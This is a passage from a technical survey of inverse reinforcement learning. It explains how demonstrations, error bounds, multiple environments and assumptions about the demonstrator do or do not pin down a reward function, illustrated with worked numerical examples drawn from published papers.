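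They also suggest two further kinds of constraint. The first applies when the researcher knows that one demonstrator beats another by at least some amount, and it requires the reward to reproduce that difference. These differences add up, so if A beats B by 0.1 and B beats C by 0.05, the best and worst policies must differ by at least 0.15, which rules out a constant reward. Under the second constraint, any action that no demonstrator took must be worse than the best available action by some margin. This is risky when all the demonstrators have missed the same good option.

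Another approach, from Lazzati and Metelli's *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), is to pick the decision whose largest possible loss over the feasible set is smallest. Suppose the aim in the two-action example is to estimate how much better action 1 is. With only the optimal demonstrator, the difference could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the safest estimate is 0.5, with an error of at most 0.5. Adding the second demonstrator narrows the range to between 0 and 0.2, so the safest estimate is 0.1, with an error of at most 0.1. This worst-case error shows whether the data are good enough for a particular purpose, even when they leave the reward uncertain. When the aim is to output a reward, the safest choice may lie outside the feasible set, much as the centre of a horseshoe lies outside the metal.

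Planning for the worst case can be too cautious and hard to compute, so the same pair also considered the average reward. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) derives the centroid, or average, of the feasible set for a single demonstrator. As with Ramachandran and Amir's posterior average, the best policy for the centroid has the smallest average loss.

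The average depends on how one weights the rewards. A uniform distribution over rewards between −1 and 1 seems neutral, but it can make some policies more likely to be optimal than others. Lazzati and Metelli instead use a uniform distribution over rewards whose optimal values and action losses stay within fixed limits, which gives every deterministic policy the same chance of being optimal. The centroids then have simple formulas, up to rescaling:

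| Assumed demonstrator | Average reward in the states it visits |
|---|---|
| Optimal, always takes the same action in a state | 1 for that action, 0 for the others |
| Soft-optimal | log π(a∣s) |
| Softmax of hard Q-values | log π(a∣s) − log of the highest action probability in s |

Computing these centroids requires no planning. For the optimal demonstrator, seeing each state once is enough to compute the centroid exactly. If there are 50 such states and the rarest appears in 5% of sufficiently long trajectories, 139 trajectories are enough with 95% probability.

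The soft-optimal centroid is, up to scale, the empty reward λ log π. Averaging gives equal weight to v and −v, so the shaping terms cancel and only the recorded action preferences remain. This reward failed when the food moved. When Lazzati and Metelli reversed the effect of the movement keys in a 10 × 10 grid, the policy trained on the centroid likewise tried to repeat the demonstrated actions. The average is therefore a neutral choice but close to imitation. The formulas also cover only one demonstrator who fits the assumed model, not several with bounded errors.

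### Where a bound could come from

A bound set below the demonstrator's actual error excludes the true reward, while one set too high doesn't exclude any rewards. Suppose the true rewards in the two-action example are 0.9 and 0.5. The second demonstrator's gap is then 0.4, so a bound of 0.2 rules out the true rewards. More data would not fix this, because it would only make the estimate of the wrong set more precise.

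The researcher also can't detect such a mistake from the set, because a constant reward satisfies every upper bound and the set is therefore never empty, however wrong the bounds are. Suppose two demonstrators prefer different actions and the researcher gives each a bound of 0.05. Any feasible reward can then differ by at most 0.05 between the two actions, so the choice seems to hardly matter. But one demonstrator may actually be much worse than the researcher thought.

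When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring validation performance and constraint violations. This works only if the researcher has an independent way to recognise good behaviour.

Poiani and colleagues give three formulas for bounding a demonstrator's error that assume only that the reward lies between 0 and 1. One covers a demonstrator who pursues the right reward but plans with the wrong transition probabilities. If these differ from the true ones by a total of at most x for every state and action, the bound is 2γx/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.9, this is 180x, while the largest possible return is 10, so the bound is useless once x exceeds 0.056, which means misplacing less than 3% of the probability.

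For a demonstrator who plans with a different discount factor γ′, the error bound is 2|γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)). With γ = 0.9 and γ′ = 0.8, this is 10, the largest possible return, so the bound again excludes nothing. The factor of two is unnecessary, because only one of the two terms in the proof can be positive when rewards are non-negative. Removing it lowers the bound to 5, which is still half the largest possible return.

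The remaining formula is for a demonstrator whose action probabilities differ from the optimal ones by a total of at most x in each state. The published bound, x/(1 − γ), is too low because its proof overlooks that different actions can lead to different states. For example, suppose a game pays 1 for each correct move and ends at the first mistake. With γ = 0.9, a perfect player earns 10 and one who errs 10% of the time earns 4.7, a gap of 5.3. The total difference in action probabilities is 0.2, so the formula gives a bound of only 2 and would exclude the true reward. A safe bound is x/(2(1 − γ)²), but here it equals 10, which is again the largest possible return.

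Measured performance might give tighter bounds if it measures what the demonstrators want. A racing team may know that a trainee's laps are three seconds slower than a professional's. If the drivers care only about lap time, that difference bounds the trainee's loss. If they also care about tyre wear or avoiding crashes, the team has to know how much these matter compared with lap time, and that weighting is part of the reward it is trying to infer.

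## When several environments determine the reward

Observing the demonstrator in a different environment can remove the ambiguity from potential shaping, which neither bounds on the demonstrator's error nor any amount of extra data from the same environment can do. The earlier agent that goes left 80% of the time may do so for the food at the end of the left passage or for the left turn itself. If someone moves the food to the right passage and the agent then goes right 80% of the time, only a reward for food explains its behaviour in both environments.

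A shaping term, γ Σ P(s′|s,a) h(s′) − h(s), depends on the transition probabilities and the discount factor. A change to the reward that does not affect behaviour in one environment therefore usually affects it in another. With two environments, the only ambiguity left in the reward comes from changes that do not affect behaviour in either.

### Choosing environments as experiments

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed letting the researcher choose the environments. They assume that the agent always takes the best action and that its reward depends only on the state. No experiment can reveal the reward's scale or a constant added to every state, but well-chosen environments can remove the other ambiguities.

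In their example, an agent in a maze heads for location x from wherever it starts. The reward may be only at x, or there may also be a small reward at location y, which lies on some of the shortest paths to x. The agent's behaviour in a maze with different walls shows that y also has a reward. In another maze, the agent prefers y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11. With a discount factor of 0.8, the reward at y must then be at least 0.8⁷, or 21%, of the reward at x.

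A researcher who could build any environment would need few experiments:

1. Pair up the states, and let the agent either stay where it is or swap to the other state in the pair. Its choice shows which state pays more. Repeating this with the winners finds the best state, and repeating it with the losers finds the worst.
2. In every other state, offer a choice between staying for good and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. Adjust α, halving the possible range each time, to find where the agent is indifferent.

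One environment can include all the pairs or all the gambles at once. With 100 states, it takes 7 experiments to find the best state, 7 to find the worst, and 7 more to estimate every reward to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In practice, experimenters have a limited choice of environments. Given a fixed list, Amin and Singh pick the environment that is guaranteed to rule out the largest volume of the remaining reward functions. They tested this method on 10 × 10 mazes in which one state had a reward of 10 and five others had a reward of 1. The best estimate from any single maze was wrong by more than 5 in some state.

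### Why two environments can be enough

An agent that always takes the best action shows only which action is best, because it makes the same choice however small the advantage. A soft-optimal agent's choice frequencies also show how large the advantage is. Cao and colleagues proved that observing a soft-optimal agent in two environments can determine the reward up to a constant, if the temperature is known. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a plain version of their condition: identification fails if shaping the reward with one function in the first environment and another function in the second can produce the same new reward.

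Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this condition into one that a computer can check. Each environment gives its own expression for the same reward:

r(s,a) = λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s′|s,a) v₁(s′)

r(s,a) = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s′|s,a) v₂(s′)

Subtracting the second from the first removes the reward:

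[v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s′|s,a) v₁(s′)] − [v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s′|s,a) v₂(s′)] = λ log [π₂(a|s) / π₁(a|s)]

The demonstrations supply the right-hand side, and the left-hand side contains the unknown values v₁ and v₂, one of each per state. With |S| states and |A| actions, this gives |S| × |A| linear equations in 2|S| unknowns.

The rank of such a system is the number of independent equations in it. Here the rank is always less than 2|S|, because adding a constant c to the reward raises every v₁ by c/(1 − γ₁) and every v₂ by c/(1 − γ₂) without changing the left-hand side. If the rank is 2|S| − 1, either expression gives the reward up to a constant. If the rank is lower, rewards that differ by more than a constant fit both records.

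The rank depends only on the transition probabilities and discount factors, so a researcher can compute it before collecting any demonstrations. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and every pair had the required rank of 35. The rank condition also held for a grid of 100 cells in which 20% of moves did not go as intended in one version and 40% in the other.

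Even then, the reward is known only for what the agent can do. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that demonstrations in a fixed environment also fail to determine the rewards of states and actions that never occur.

### Two agents who differ in patience

Changing the discount factor can replace changing the dynamics. Suppose an agent moves between two states, A and B, and can stay or switch at each step. The reward is 1 per step in A and 0 in B, whatever the agent does, and the temperature is 1. The agent has the same future choices in both states, so being in A is worth exactly 1 more than being in B. The log odds of choosing A therefore equal the discount factor γ. An agent with γ = 0.9 chooses A 71% of the time, and one with γ = 0.5 chooses it 62% of the time.

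Taken alone, the patient agent's record also fits a reward that is the same for all the states but 0.9 higher for the act of heading for A than for heading for B. Under that reward, the future doesn't matter, so the impatient agent would also head for A 71% of the time. It actually does so 62% of the time, which rules this reward out.

Only two explanations fit the equations. Let x be how much more A is worth than B to the patient agent, and let y be the same difference for the impatient agent. The table shows what each record implies about the rewards.

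| Difference in reward | From the patient agent | From the impatient agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Staying in A minus switching out of A | 0.9 − 0.9x | 0.5 − 0.5y |
| Staying in A minus staying in B | 0.9 + 0.1x | 0.5 + 0.5y |

The agents share a reward, so the two expressions in each row must be equal. The only solution is x = y = 1. Staying and switching then give the same reward in A, and staying in A gives 1 more than staying in B.

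Rolland and colleagues give a shorter test for agents who share an environment and differ only in patience. Each other action's transition matrix is subtracted from that of the first action, and the stacked differences must have rank |S| − 1. Here the difference between "stay" and "switch" has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The second row is the first with its signs reversed, so the rank is 1, which is |S| − 1.

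The rank is |S| − 1 exactly when the agent's action affects the expected value at the next step of every non-constant function of the state.

This method requires the researcher to know both discount factors, which are usually no easier to observe than the reward. A deadline can also determine the reward, with only one agent. At the last step, only the immediate reward matters, while one step earlier the agent also considers where it will end up. Suppose the environment is deterministic, and the agent can remain in its starting state and reach every other state within d steps. Cao and colleagues prove that policies over d + 1 steps then determine a reward that doesn't change over time, up to a constant, provided the researcher knows what each final state is worth. In the two-state example, two steps are enough.

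### What actions cannot change

A chess knight lands on a square of the opposite colour at every move. If black squares gave a bonus, the knight would receive it on every second move whichever moves it made, so its moves could never reveal the bonus.

The colour of the square is an exogenous variable, a part of the state that the agent's actions cannot affect. Weather and share prices are more common examples. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes such a variable, the reward cannot be determined from any number of environments, even if the variable behaves differently in each. Suppose an ice-cream seller likes sunshine for its own sake. We may learn from the seller's choices how much more a sale is worth on a sunny day, but not how much the seller enjoys the sunshine, because that enjoyment comes with every choice and cancels out when we compare them.

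In an investment model, a firm chose how much to invest given its capital and its exogenous productivity, each of which had 20 possible levels. Identification required the equations to have rank 799. With two environments, their rank was 552, which left 248 degrees of freedom instead of one.

Exogenous productivity explains only 20 of these. Another cause is that the two environments differed only in how much productivity fluctuated. Investment changed capital in the same way in both, so shaping with any function of capital altered both rewards identically and could not be detected. To remove shaping, a researcher should therefore vary the effects of the actions, because varying background conditions such as productivity may not be enough.

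### Several tasks in one environment

Observing several tasks with different rewards in one environment doesn't remove the ambiguity due to shaping. A second task adds another policy but also another unknown reward, so there are no two expressions for the same reward to set equal. The table gives the number of unknowns for an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, at a known temperature.

| Data | Unknown rewards | Independent numbers in the policies | Degrees of freedom left |
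|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One task, one environment | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Two tasks, one environment | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 100 tasks, one environment | 4,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| One task, two environments | 40 | 60 | 1 at best |

A hierarchical model cannot recover what is missing, even when it learns the shared prior from the demonstrations. Adding the same shaping term to every task's reward leaves those demonstrations exactly as probable as before, so only the hyperprior can favour one version. (The theorem on unlabelled mixtures likewise removes shaping by a convention.)

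Knowing how the rewards differ is not enough either. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) consider a person whose reward has an unknown part common to all tasks, such as courtesy to other drivers, and a known part for each task, such as a bonus for parking. They show that a learner who changes only the known part can find the common part to within ε from about log(1/ε) demonstrations in one fixed environment.

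Yet adding a shaping term to the common part would leave all of those demonstrations unchanged. The result avoids this problem by assuming that the reward depends only on the state and that the person can always either stay put or move to one reference state. Under those conditions, only a constant shaping term depends on the state alone.

The shared rows that Tran and colleagues use likewise fill in only missing behaviour. To recover rewards from behaviour, they assume that in each state a known weighted average of the rewards equals a known number.

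Adding more tasks does not test that assumption. For the patient agent above, the common convention that rewards average zero across actions assigns +0.45 to heading for A and −0.45 to heading for B. That reward fits the patient agent perfectly, but it wrongly predicts that the impatient agent heads for A 71% of the time.

### Features, sparsity and rank

Restricting the possible rewards can compensate for having too few environments. In the investment model, suppose the researcher knows that the reward is a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment. The 8,000 unknown rewards, one for each combination of 400 states and 20 actions, then reduce to three unknown weights. Rolland and colleagues add these weights to the unknowns in the equations, and the rank rises to 803, which is 2|S| + 3. The data then determine the reward exactly, including the constant, because no combination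 of the three features is constant across all states and actions.

A strong enough restriction on the reward can make one environment sufficient. If the researcher knows that the reward in the two-state example depends only on the state, then staying in A and switching out of it must earn the same reward. The patient agent's record then gives 0.9 − 0.9x = 0, so x = 1, and the impatient agent's record is unnecessary. But the method would give the same answer if this assumption were false and the agent were actually rewarded for heading for A.

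Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, use weaker assumptions for rewards that can change over time before a deadline. One is sparsity, that the reward changes as seldom as possible. Their algorithm works backwards from the deadline, extending each period for as long as one reward can explain every policy in it before starting a new period. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes. Sparsity helps, as a deadline does, because one reward has to explain several different policies.

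Their other assumption is low rank, meaning that the rewards at all times are combinations of the same few features, which the researcher doesn't need to know. Finding the smallest number of features is computationally hard, so they solve a convex approximation. Both methods choose the simplest reward that fits the demonstrations, but the true reward may be more complicated.

### Transfer without full identification

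Predicting behaviour in one new environment requires weaker conditions than identifying the reward. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward compatible with the observed environments gives the right policy in a new one if and only if observing a demonstrator there would not narrow down the reward any further. This is also a condition on ranks.

They tested it on a grid with wind, which pushes the agent one cell in a random direction. The wind is exogenous, so the reward is never fully identifiable. After demonstrations under four wind distributions, further demonstrations added nothing, and the inferred reward gave the optimal policy under new wind distributions. The reward from the investment model also transferred to a firm whose productivity fluctuated much more. Investment affected that firm's capital in the same way, so the hidden shaping did no harm.

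Amin and colleagues bound the number of mistakes a learner makes even when an adversary picks the tasks. For each task, the learner proposes a policy. If the policy loses more than ε, it counts as a mistake and the person gives a demonstration. The learner keeps an ellipsoid that contains all the rewards still possible and acts on the reward at its centre. Every mistake rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the learner encloses what remains in a smaller one. With d states, the number of mistakes is at most of order d² log(d/ε). The learner may never find the reward, for example if the adversary repeats one task forever, but in that case it needs only one demonstration.

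### Environments that barely differ

A rank condition either holds or fails, so it does not show how much data a researcher needs. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with a good state that has reward 1 and a bad state that has reward 0. In the first environment, actions have no effect. In the second, the only action with an effect is one in the bad state that raises the probability of staying there by β.

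The rank condition holds for any β above zero. But with β = 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent avoids the harmful action 50.2% of the time under the true reward and 49.8% under the reversed reward, which is −1 in the good state. This gap would equal two standard errors only after about 50,000 choices in the bad state.

Mistaking one reward for the other lowers the agent's return when its actions affect which state it reaches. Suppose that in a new environment one action keeps the agent in the bad state and every other action leads to the good state. (The paper's formula swaps the two states, but this version reproduces the paper's result.) An agent trained on the reversed reward remains in the bad state 96% of the time. It loses 4.81 of the best possible return of 16.2, which includes the bonus for unpredictability.

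Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different two environments are. The reward changes that are harmless in an environment form a flat subspace, like a line or a plane, and two such subspaces meet at certain angles. The smallest angle is always zero, because adding a constant is harmless everywhere. The second-smallest, θ, determines how well two environments separate rewards. If the demonstrators in both are within ε̂ of optimal under the inferred reward, the loss in any new environment is at most proportional to

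ε̂ / sin²(θ/2)

Reducing θ from 60° to 6° makes this bound about 91 times as large. The constant of proportionality is also large and grows exponentially with the planning horizon, so the bound is useful for identifying which factors matter but rarely gives a useful number. In the grid experiments, one demonstrator faced a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger wind increased θ and improved both the inferred reward and its transfer.

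With one environment, a more limited result has been proved, that the inferred reward transfers approximately to environments whose largest angle with the original is small. This may be enough for a robot whose joints have worn slightly, but not for one that has to work in a different building.

Errors in the transition probabilities cause a related problem, because even small ones can make a rank-deficient system appear to have full rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore require the second-smallest singular value of the estimated system, which measures its distance from a lower rank, to exceed a multiple of the error in the transition matrices. That multiple is about 2.5 for four actions and a discount factor of 0.9.

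### Choosing the next environment

It is often easier to change the friction of a table or the walls of a maze than to collect more demonstrations. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a method that chooses environments in which the current beliefs about the reward could lead to the largest loss. The method needed fewer demonstrations than choosing environments at random, but it had no guarantee on how many it would need. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) provides such a guarantee for a method that chooses from a fixed list of environments.

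The method measures information with a Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the optimal soft value with respect to the reward weights. The first derivatives are the expected feature counts, so the Hessian measures how quickly the agent's behaviour changes with the weights. If a change in the weights would not affect behaviour in some environment, the curvature in that direction is zero, and no number of demonstrations there can reveal the change.

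For a single choice between two options at temperature 1, the curvature with respect to the gap in reward is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first option. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.01 when p is 99%. Near-certain choices therefore show which option is better but give little information about how much better.

The method has two phases:

1. In the warm-up, it requests demonstrations in each environment in turn. The Hessian depends on the unknown reward, so the method needs a rough estimate before it can choose well.
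2. In the active phase, it picks the environment that would add the most information relative to what it already has, then updates the reward and repeats.

Suppose earlier demonstrations have supplied 100 units of information about one weight and 2 about another. An environment that would add 10 units about the first weight has a gain of 0.1, and one that would add 1 unit about the second weight has a gain of 0.5, so the method picks the second environment.

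After the warm-up, the largest loss in any environment on the list shrinks as 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of rounds of demonstrations. The loss shrinks faster than the errors in the weights, which shrink only as 1/√n, because near the optimum it grows with the square of those errors. The length of the list affects only the warm-up, not this rate. In environments outside the list, parts of the reward that no listed environment reveals may cause a further loss that never shrinks.

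Villin and colleagues tested the method on lists of ten random environments with 20 states each. The table gives the largest loss, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations. The environments in the "even" lists all differed from each other to a similar degree, while some in the "uneven" lists were nearly redundant.

| Choice of environment | Even list | Uneven list |
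|---|---:|---:|
| Active, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active, with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| *Environment Design* | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One fixed environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

On the even lists, using several environments made by far the largest difference, and how the method chose among them hardly mattered. Active choice helped on the uneven lists because it avoided environments that gave the same information as others.

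The largest reduction in demonstrations came with a list of 100 mazes, where the active method without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that taking turns reached with 100. The theorem covers a different version, which used a third of its demonstrations on a warm-up and caught up only after about 60. The long list also favoured active choice, since taking turns with 100 demonstrations means visiting every maze exactly once.

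The method often picked mazes that had no route to any goal. In such a maze, a soft-optimal agent wanders at random, which shows that all the squares it can reach have the same reward. The experiments used small environments, a known temperature and rewards that were linear in known features, so they do not show how well the method would work with human demonstrators.

### Teaching across environments

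A teacher who already knows the reward can choose environments to convey it. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. If every route through a house crosses exactly two metres of carpet, no feedback about those routes can show whether the carpet is good or bad. The teacher can resolve this by giving feedback about routes in a second house, where one route avoids carpet.

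The teacher never makes mistakes, so each piece of feedback rules out the reward weights that would rank two trajectories in the wrong order. The method lists every such constraint that the training environments could produce. It then picks environments one at a time, always taking the one that adds the most new constraints, and afterwards picks pieces of feedback in the same way.

The feedback can be demonstrations, comparisons of two trajectories, corrections or emergency stops. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed down the reward most, because each one implies that the demonstrated trajectory is better than many others. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed it down most, because they can rank any two trajectories, including two bad ones.

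Larian and colleagues generated 50 small grid worlds with a common reward and held out 10 for testing. Rewards learned from the feedback their method chose led to no loss in the held-out worlds, while the same amount of randomly chosen feedback left a clear loss. Results were similar in a second set of worlds with lava. With demonstrations, the method used an average of 4.3 grid worlds, and random choice used 5.2. Random choice did worse despite covering more environments, so the constraints the feedback supplied mattered more than the number of environments it came from.

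A researcher who doesn't know the reward cannot use this method directly, because the teacher needs the true reward to work out the constraints. But the method shows how few well-chosen environments can be enough.

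## What a wrong model of the demonstrator does to the reward

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) uses an example to show how much an inferred reward depends on the assumed link between rewards and behaviour. A student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A method that assumes the student plans well infers that the student wanted to lose sleep over the deadline and then miss it. One that assumes short-sighted planning may infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. One that allows for people underestimating how long tasks take can infer that the student wanted to finish on time.

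Even with observations from several environments, the inferred reward depends on the assumed model of the demonstrator, because the equations that compare environments treat the demonstrator's way of planning as known.

### Two standards for a correct reward

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define exactly when a wrong model is harmless. Let f be the researcher's model, which turns a reward into a policy, and let g be the way the demonstrator actually does this. The demonstrator has the reward R*, so with unlimited data the researcher observes the policy g(R*) and infers a reward R for which

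f(R) = g(R*)

The model f is robust to g if R is equivalent to R* whatever R* is. (The definition also requires f to give an equivalent reward when it is the right model, and to be able to explain every policy that g produces.)

Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker standard requires R and R* to have the same optimal policies, and the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order. The stricter standard matters when a machine cannot find the best policy and has to choose among imperfect ones. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies alike exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, positive scaling and redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. Both standards apply to a single environment, so a reward that meets them may fail in another.

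### Wrong temperatures and wrong choice rules

In most cases, a wrong model of the demonstrator does no harm if the demonstrator acts exactly as the model predicts for some reward equivalent to the true one, because the researcher then infers that equivalent reward. If the demonstrator acts in any other way, the researcher infers a reward that is not equivalent. To find every harmless error in the model, one therefore lists the changes that keep the reward equivalent and works out what behaviour the model predicts after each.

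Under the stricter standard, the harmless changes are shaping, scaling and redistribution. Shaping and redistribution leave a soft-optimal policy as it was. Scaling the reward has the same effect as changing the temperature, so a wrong temperature is the only error that the soft-optimal model tolerates. The same holds for the Boltzmann model, the softmax of hard Q-values that Ramachandran and Amir used. (This covers one demonstrator. Ignoring differences in temperature within a mixed group can still confuse their goals.)

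Under the weaker standard, a change to the reward is harmless if it keeps the same actions optimal, so the Boltzmann model tolerates much more error about the demonstrator. The model gives the highest value to the most frequent action in each state. If that action is optimal, the inferred reward has the right optimal policies, however the demonstrator distributes the remaining choices.

If the model assumes strict optimality, a demonstrator who departs in any way from the behaviour it predicts leads to a reward with different optimal policies. This is because harmless changes to the reward keep the same set of best actions, so they don't change the predicted behaviour.

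| Assumed model | Errors that keep the ranking of all policies | Errors that keep the optimal policies |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | Wrong temperature | Any, if the best actions are the most frequent |
| Soft-optimal | Wrong temperature | Wrong temperature, and others with no simple description |
| Strictly optimal | None; fails even without errors | None |

Some of these failures are harmless. If a driver has two equally good routes and uses only one, the strict model implies that the other is worse. The inferred reward is then wrong, but a machine that follows it still takes an optimal route.

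Other failures are serious, even when the assumed model and the true one are both standard. The soft-optimal visitor described earlier, at temperature 1, leaves by a door worth 1 only 35% of the time and otherwise enters a room with three exits worth 0.5 each. A researcher who assumes the Boltzmann model concludes that each exit is worth 0.6 more than the door, when each is actually worth 0.5 less.

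### A wrong discount factor

Suppose a person can take a direct route worth 5, or a detour that pays nothing on the first step and 6 on the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, the detour is worth 5.4, so at temperature 1 the person takes it 60% of the time. A researcher knows that the direct route is worth 5 but assumes a discount factor of 0.8. Any rewards for the two steps of the detour then fit perfectly if

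first + 0.8 × second = 5.4

| Inferred rewards for the two steps | Value of the detour at 0.8 | Value of the detour at 0.9 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 and 6.75 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| 5.4 and 0 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 13.4 and −10 | 5.4 | 4.4 |

With rewards of 13.4 and −10, the detour is worth less than the direct route at the person's real discount factor, so the inferred reward favours the wrong route. The error is smaller if the researcher knows that the first step has no reward, because the inferred reward for the second step is then 6.75 instead of 6. A machine that also plans with a discount factor of 0.8 would take the detour, as the person does, because the errors in the reward and the discount factor cancel. They no longer cancel if the delay changes. For example, if the same prize and a reward of 6.5 were both available immediately, the machine would wrongly choose the prize.

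Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. If a model's behaviour does not change under potential shaping, and actions affect the next state somewhere in the environment, even a tiny error in the discount factor can produce a reward with the wrong optimal policies. As in the table, the proof uses a shaping term that cancels at one discount factor but leaves a remainder at any other. If the term is large enough, the remainder outweighs the rest of the reward.

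A similar argument applies to errors in the transition probabilities, with redistribution in place of shaping. Suppose every move on a grid slips to one of the two neighbouring diagonals two times in three. One reward gives 1 for any movement to the right. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for moving diagonally right. Both give the corresponding leftward movements the same values with the opposite sign. On average, each reward gives 1 for trying to go right, so they produce the same behaviour. If nothing slipped, they would favour opposite directions. A researcher who does not know about the slipping infers the same reward in both cases and must be badly wrong in at least one of them.

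These results use all-or-nothing standards, which count a tiny error as a failure. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measure how wrong the reward can be. Their distance removes shaping and redistribution, scales both rewards to length one, and halves the distance between them. It is 0 if the rewards rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. With any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, the standard models cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5. That corresponds to an angle of 60° between the rewards. (The paper equates 0.5 with nearly perpendicular rewards, but those are about 0.71 apart.)

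The guarantee fails because of the worst reward that fits the demonstrations, and that reward may be strange. If the researcher above had assumed 0.899 instead of 0.8, reversing the preference would take a reward of about 365 on the first step and −400 on the second. An algorithm designed to favour small or simple rewards would be unlikely to return these values. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case and that limiting the possible rewards may avoid some of the failures. This can work only if the true reward lies within the limits. Errors in the assumed discounting are hard to avoid, because published estimates of how people discount the future differ widely.

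### Does a small error in behaviour stay small?

The 2024 paper also shows that the inferred reward can rank policies in almost the opposite order to the true reward, even if the demonstrator's policy is always close to the one the model predicts. This holds for any model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward. For example, two options worth 0.01 and 0 give choice probabilities of 50.25% and 49.75% at temperature 1. Moving half a percentage point from the first option to the second reverses the inferred preference.

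Requiring every reward to have the same size does not prevent this, because nearly all of that size can be shaping. Fixing the size after removing the shaping would help, but at a known temperature this assumes that the demonstrator's choices are not close to random in at least one state. The theorem is less worrying than the one on discount factors, since nearly random behaviour reveals little about preferences anyway.

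Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful result. They also find cases where a tiny error in the model causes a huge error in the reward, but they give conditions under which the reward error grows at most in proportion to the model error. Skalse and Abate object that many of these results need strong log-concavity, a condition that the likelihood falls off steeply in every direction from its peak. The likelihood is flat in the directions of potential shaping, so the condition fails unless a convention removes the shaping. They also object that the raw distance between rewards can be a misleading measure of error.

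Villin and colleagues prove a related guarantee for their method of choosing environments. They assume that a reward close to the true one explains the demonstrator's behaviour, for example because the demonstrator is slightly mistaken about a task's aim. The learned reward then transfers to new environments as well as the demonstrator does, apart from the usual error from limited data. The guarantee also covers a wrong temperature, provided the rescaled weights stay within the range the method allows. It does not cover a demonstrator whose planning errors imply very different rewards.

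### Preferences or irrationality

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that a researcher cannot avoid assuming a model of the demonstrator by inferring it along with the reward from behaviour alone. The paper describes a person by a pair (p, R), where R is the reward and the planner p turns any reward into a policy. The planner includes all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair explains the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

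Every reward is part of some pair that explains the policy, because one can always choose a planner that returns π whatever the reward. Suppose an agent always walks to the passage that contains food. All of these pairs explain the behaviour perfectly:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Does what best achieves the reward | Positive for food |
| Does what worst achieves the reward | Negative for food |
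| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each observed action, 0 for all others |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each observed action, 0 for all others |
| Acts from habit, whatever the reward | Zero everywhere |

A rational agent that likes food and an anti-rational agent that dislikes it behave identically in every environment, so moving the food does not help tell them apart. This ambiguity is worse than the one from potential shaping, which a second environment can remove.

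The possible loss is also large. Suppose a machine has to choose between two options for someone whose rewards lie between −1 and 1. The wrong option can give that person 2 less reward than the right one. If the machine knows nothing about the reward, the safest policy is to toss a coin, which limits the expected loss to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, more generally, for any policy, some reward makes the loss at least half of the worst possible.

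Scientists usually prefer the simplest of the explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Applying a planner to a reward takes almost no code, so no pair that produces the policy can be much simpler than the policy. The pair with a habit and a zero reward adds only a few instructions to the policy, so it is close to the minimum. This holds even if the shortest program for the policy works by planning a route to food, because the habit can contain that whole program.

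Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only two minus signs, so simplicity cannot favour someone's real preferences over the exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible explanation of human behaviour is more complex than the empty ones, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. For example, it has to specify how much having just seen an irrelevant number changes the price people would pay for chocolate or wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and the same person may change their mind. All of the simplicity results assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any pair look simple.

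### What modest assumptions can rule out

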